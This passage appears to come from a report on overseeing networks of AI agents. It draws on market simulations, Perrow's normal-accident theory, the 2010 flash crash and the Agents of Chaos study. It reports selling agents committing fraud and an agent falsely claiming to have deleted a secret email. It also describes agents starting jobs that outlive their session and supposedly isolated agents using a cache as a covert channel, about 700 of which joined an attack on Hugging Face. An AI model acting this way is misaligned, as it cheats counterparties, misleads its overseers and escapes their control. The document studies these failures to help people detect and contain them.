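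*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated market to study how agents treat owners on the other side of a deal. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit, but only when the search results were ideal. They did much worse as the market grew.

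All the models also strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality. A business in such a market would gain more by speeding up its agent than by improving its service. If every business did so, none would gain an advantage, and customers would receive no better service. As with screening, each owner's sensible choice could leave the group worse off. Bansal and colleagues used models from 2025 and invented businesses, so the results may not carry over to real markets.

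Sellers may also know more than buyers, as a mechanic knows better than a driver which repairs a car needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares agents in such markets with people in earlier experiments. When the selling agents were told to serve their own interests, or had no stated objective, their rate of fraud was often close to 100%. Buyers still usually kept a larger share of the gains than in human markets, because competition pushed prices down. Most sales tended to go to a single seller.

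In the human experiments, letting buyers verify which service they had received made the market much more efficient, but it had no consistent effect of this kind with agents. Markets were by far the most efficient when the selling agents were instructed to care about others' results as well as their own. This suggests that an entry standard for an agent market should cover the agents' objectives as well as their security. But a seller gives up profit by adopting such an objective, so it has little reason to do so unless the market requires it.

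An owner may not notice that its agent is doing badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item on average than those with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. The average deal was worth about $22, so these differences are substantial, yet participants did not clearly notice the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. Owners who can't see that they are losing money this way have little reason to pay for a better agent. However, the experiment was small and took place among colleagues, who may have had little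 reason to bargain hard.

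## Can people still see, contain and stop linked agents?

The owners in Project Deal had a week to notice that a weaker agent was costing them money. A failure that passes between agents in seconds leaves owners much less time. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied failures that develop faster than operators can understand them. He concluded that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them.

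### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes systems by two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't quickly make sense of. It has *tight coupling* if there is little slack between the parts. Where a system has both, two small failures can combine and bring it down before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, not because it is common.

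Something similar could happen to the acquisition report. Suppose the contracts agent runs out of database searches and falls back on last year's loan agreement. The accounts agent finds that its debt figure no longer matches the agreement, so it goes back to last year's filings. Although each agent has reacted sensibly to a minor problem, the agreement and the filings now match, and a checkpoint that looks for contradictions lets the outdated debt figure through.

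Perrow argued that complex interactions and tight coupling need opposite kinds of management. Complex interactions need local judgment, because central managers can't write instructions for problems nobody foresaw. Tight coupling needs central command and rehearsed responses, because there is no time for discussion and one person's improvisation may upset everything connected to it. An organization that needs both kinds of management can't fully have either. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) favored building such systems from modules, so that a failure in one would not spread to the rest. He thought society should abandon systems that could cause a catastrophe and couldn't be divided this way, including existing nuclear plants.

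### Organizations with good safety records

Other researchers replied that some organizations manage both central and local control. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karl Weick and others studied what they called *high-reliability organizations*, including two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. A carrier has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Training makes people respond to a crisis in the same way, so their local decisions fit together without an order from above.

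In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes. The staff also knew almost everything technical about their work, so it was hardly complex in Perrow's sense.

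But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or decouple its parts. Dulac and colleagues do agree with Perrow that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

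To test the two theories fairly, observers would have to judge which systems are complex and tightly coupled before looking at their accident records. If Perrow is right, some of these systems would have serious accidents even under excellent management, whereas his critics expect good organization to keep such accidents very rare. A clean record at one plant is weak evidence, since a plant with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. The chance that a hundred such plants would all do so is only about 1 in 23,000.

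The test also needs a rule for deciding which accidents count. Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blames them on bad management, but critics could object that almost any accident looks like bad management afterwards. Teams of agents would be easier to study than reactors because a developer can run the same team thousands of times in a simulation, keep its procedures constant and change only how quickly the agents react to one another.

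A sailor on a carrier can abort a landing but can't order one. This limit is useful because an unnecessary abort only means another approach, whereas a bad landing may destroy the aircraft. A developer could likewise let any agent hold back a payment but require a person to release it. This arrangement works only when stopping is the safer choice, which is not always the case.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

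One of the best-documented failures among linked automated systems is the *flash crash*, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

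| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, absorb much of the selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | These traders sell what they have bought, and the fund manager's program sells faster |
| 2:44–2:45 | The high-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly back and forth |
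| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| After the halt | The price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:51 | The fund manager's program stops selling |

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains how high-frequency trading could speed up the fund manager's program, which sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until the volume reached 20,000, it would sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reprints the official summary, reports that these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell by more than 5% in four and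 a half minutes.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The seller followed its rule, and the high-frequency traders avoided holding too many contracts. They exchanged no messages, but each reacted to trading that the others had caused. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar failure in the Mars Polar Lander. As its specification required, the lander's software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as proof of landing, and it shut down the engines too early.

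The halt seems to have helped by interrupting the rapid trading long enough for other buyers to arrive. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased. The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market for more than five minutes afterwards, so the recovery didn't depend on stopping the agent that started the trouble. The timing is strong evidence that the halt helped, but nobody can know how the price would have moved without it. Euromoney's *Circular trading* reports that some traders found the official account of the crash unconvincing.

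Stopping can do harm, as trading in individual shares during the flash crash showed. Many firms' systems withdrew when prices moved sharply. This protected each firm but removed buyers everyone else relied on, and some shares traded at absurd prices. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that slowing one exchange alone had made matters worse.

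The SEC therefore approved a rule in June 2010 that required all US stock markets to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). An advisory committee thought that the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short after major news (FOW, *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

### When is it safe to stop an agent?

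The E-Mini halt was relatively safe because most trades could wait five seconds and because it applied to everyone in that market at once. An agent balancing a power grid can't wait, so if a supervisor stops it, another system has to take over immediately.

Stopping one agent can also mislead those that rely on it. Suppose the accounts agent reports only unusual lease treatments. If it is stopped, the valuation agent receives no report, assumes the treatment is the usual one, and sets a price. The system therefore needs to tell every dependent agent that the accounts agent has stopped, and to hold any decision that needs its answer.

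The timing of a stop also matters. If an agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, its replacement may pay again. Stopping is safer between complete steps, each with a saved and tested result. But when an agent is doing serious damage, a supervisor may have to stop it at once and repair the records later.

Dependence also makes false alarms more expensive. Suppose halting a faulty agent would prevent 20,000 in damage. If the halt costs 500 in delayed work, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. If ten other agents have to wait and the halt costs 5,000, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 25%. A substitute that can do the stopped agent's job lowers the threshold again, which makes people freer to intervene.

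Finally, something has to change during the halt, because agents that resume with the same histories and instructions may go straight back to what they were doing. In the E-Mini market, the pause gave new buyers time to act. For a team of agents, the change might be a corrected instruction or a document that settles the disagreement.

### What each design lets a supervisor do

| Design | Observation | Tracing responsibility | Interruption | Recovery |
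|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One history, perhaps very long | One agent made every decision | One stop halts all the work | Restart from a saved point |
| Independent | Many unconnected records | Each answer comes from one agent | Easy to stop one agent alone | Replace the failed agent |
| Centralized | The coordinator's record gives an overview | The instruction or the work may be at fault | The coordinator can stop giving out work | Reassign a subtask, or restore the coordinator's plan |
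| Decentralized | No single record covers the exchange | A claim may have passed through many agents | Others may continue, or wait for the stopped agent | Find and correct everything that used the bad output |

A coordinator lets a supervisor monitor linked agents in one place, but its record leaves out most of what its subagents read. If five subagents each read 40,000 tokens and return 1,000-token summaries, the coordinator receives 2.5% as many tokens as they read. If the coordinator fails, no agent assigns new work or combines the results, and the subagents may keep following instructions that no longer make sense.

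Separate agents are easy to stop one at a time, but together they can cause a problem that you can't see in any single agent's record. If ten agents each send the same lawyer 30 questions in a day, each agent's record looks reasonable, but the lawyer receives 300 questions. A supervisor therefore has to monitor the shared resource, in this case the lawyer's time, as well as the agents.

A peer mesh is the hardest arrangement to reconstruct afterwards. The regulators' investigation of the flash crash found no single agent to blame, and *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". Developers can make tracing easier by recording, for each output, which agent produced it, from which inputs and on whose instructions. This record establishes the sequence of events, but people still have to decide how to divide responsibility among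 the agent's owner, the company that supplied its model and the person who gave the instruction.

### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had twenty AI researchers interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to cause failures. Four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, its own virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that lets agents keep memories, schedule tasks and change their own instructions. The study looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures happen.

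In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The instruction required a reply every time and set no end, so the conversation was not spontaneous. It went on for at least nine days, during which the agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work. They used about 60,000 tokens, less than 1% of what Pushkin and Abbé's method used in solving one puzzle. A supervisor who watched only for a jump in token use would probably have missed the exchange.

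Work that an agent starts during a conversation can continue after the conversation ends. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to monitor a file that Ash was also updating. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Another agent, Flux, set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. To shut down an agent, a supervisor therefore needs a list of every program and scheduled task it has started, and a way to stop them without the agent's help.

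An agent's report of what it did is a poor substitute for checking. An agent called Ash claimed to have deleted an email containing a secret, but it had only reset its local email program. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail and left the message in the online mailbox. People can also misread what agents are doing. Before the nine-day test, the agents' owner saw a long exchange between agents, mistook it for an endless loop and shut down Flux, although a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

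The researchers also found that outsiders could interrupt an agent. One agent, Ash, had named several people in a public post without their consent. One of those people rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded more, until Ash agreed to leave the chat server and refused to help uninvolved users. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept replying because it had no way to mute itself. Its owner ended this by telling it to stay. An aircraft carrier can let any sailor abort a landing because everyone on deck belongs to the crew, but on an open channel a system has to verify who is asking an agent to stop, or anyone can put it out of service.

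Even the owner of an agent may not know who has interrupted it. Quinn, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" while answering questions about Hong Kong politics and censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to the model's provider, but to a user they looked like an ordinary technical fault.

These failures came from an early, unreliable setup. Scheduled tasks often didn't run, and the agents usually waited for people to tell them what to do. Better software could fix some of the problems, such as the missing mute function. But if agents acted more often without instructions, people would have fewer natural opportunities to notice a mistake.

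### Looking for failures before deployment

Reid and colleagues propose ways to look for such problems before an organization relies on a team of agents. They begin with six ways a team can fail. The examples here apply them to the acquisition report.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent misreads a figure and the others build on it |
| Communication failure | A summary leaves out how the agent treated leases |
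| Monoculture collapse | Agents on the same model all misread one clause |
| Conformity bias | An agent drops its correct reading because the others disagree |
| Deficient theory of mind | The contracts agent assumes that the accounts agent knows about a new loan |
| Mixed motives | An agent overstates problems because its score depends on how many it finds |

They illustrate the cascade with a manufacturer. A forecasting agent handles complicated market data well but reads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. Testing the purchasing agent alone would not reveal the misreading, because it calculates the right order for the forecast it receives.

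No single test is enough, so Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, records of real operation, comparisons with a suitable baseline and *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Testing should start where a failure could do little harm and move in gradual stages to where it could do more. The buyer could first test the agents on past acquisitions, then run them alongside its accountants without affecting a deal, and only later use them on a small purchase.

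Diagrams can help designers decide what to simulate. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes a graphical language from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems. One kind of diagram maps the links among agents, people and their environment, and another shows how signals and feedback change behavior over time. Such diagrams could show a loop like the one between trading volume and selling in the flash crash, if the designer knows about both links.

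Perrow's argument is a reason to test failures in combination. With ten agents, there are 10 ways to disable one, 45 ways to disable two and 120 ways to disable three. A developer can try all of these, but each agent can also fail in many other ways, so the full list soon becomes too long to test. Rare failures also take many runs to detect. A team that fails disastrously in 1% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a disaster. Reid and colleagues add that any agent needs retesting after a software update, because a new model version can change how the whole team behaves.

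These methods assume that one organization controls all the agents. They help the organization identify failures and estimate how likely those failures are, but leave it to decide which risks it can accept. A firm whose agents deal with other firms' agents can test its own agents this way, but it may have to guess how the others will react.

Developers also have to check that agents meant to be separate stay separate while they run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a software cache as a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

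Developers can run a simple check by putting a different harmless phrase in each agent's files and searching the other agents' inputs and outputs for it. If a phrase turns up where it shouldn't, the agents have a channel the developer overlooked. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because agents may rarely use a channel they have. Without a reminder to check their workspace, the GPT-6 Astra agents at Tampere used their shared store in only 1 of 50 runs. At that rate, ten test runs would have an 82% chance of missing the channel, so the search has to continue after the agents start work.
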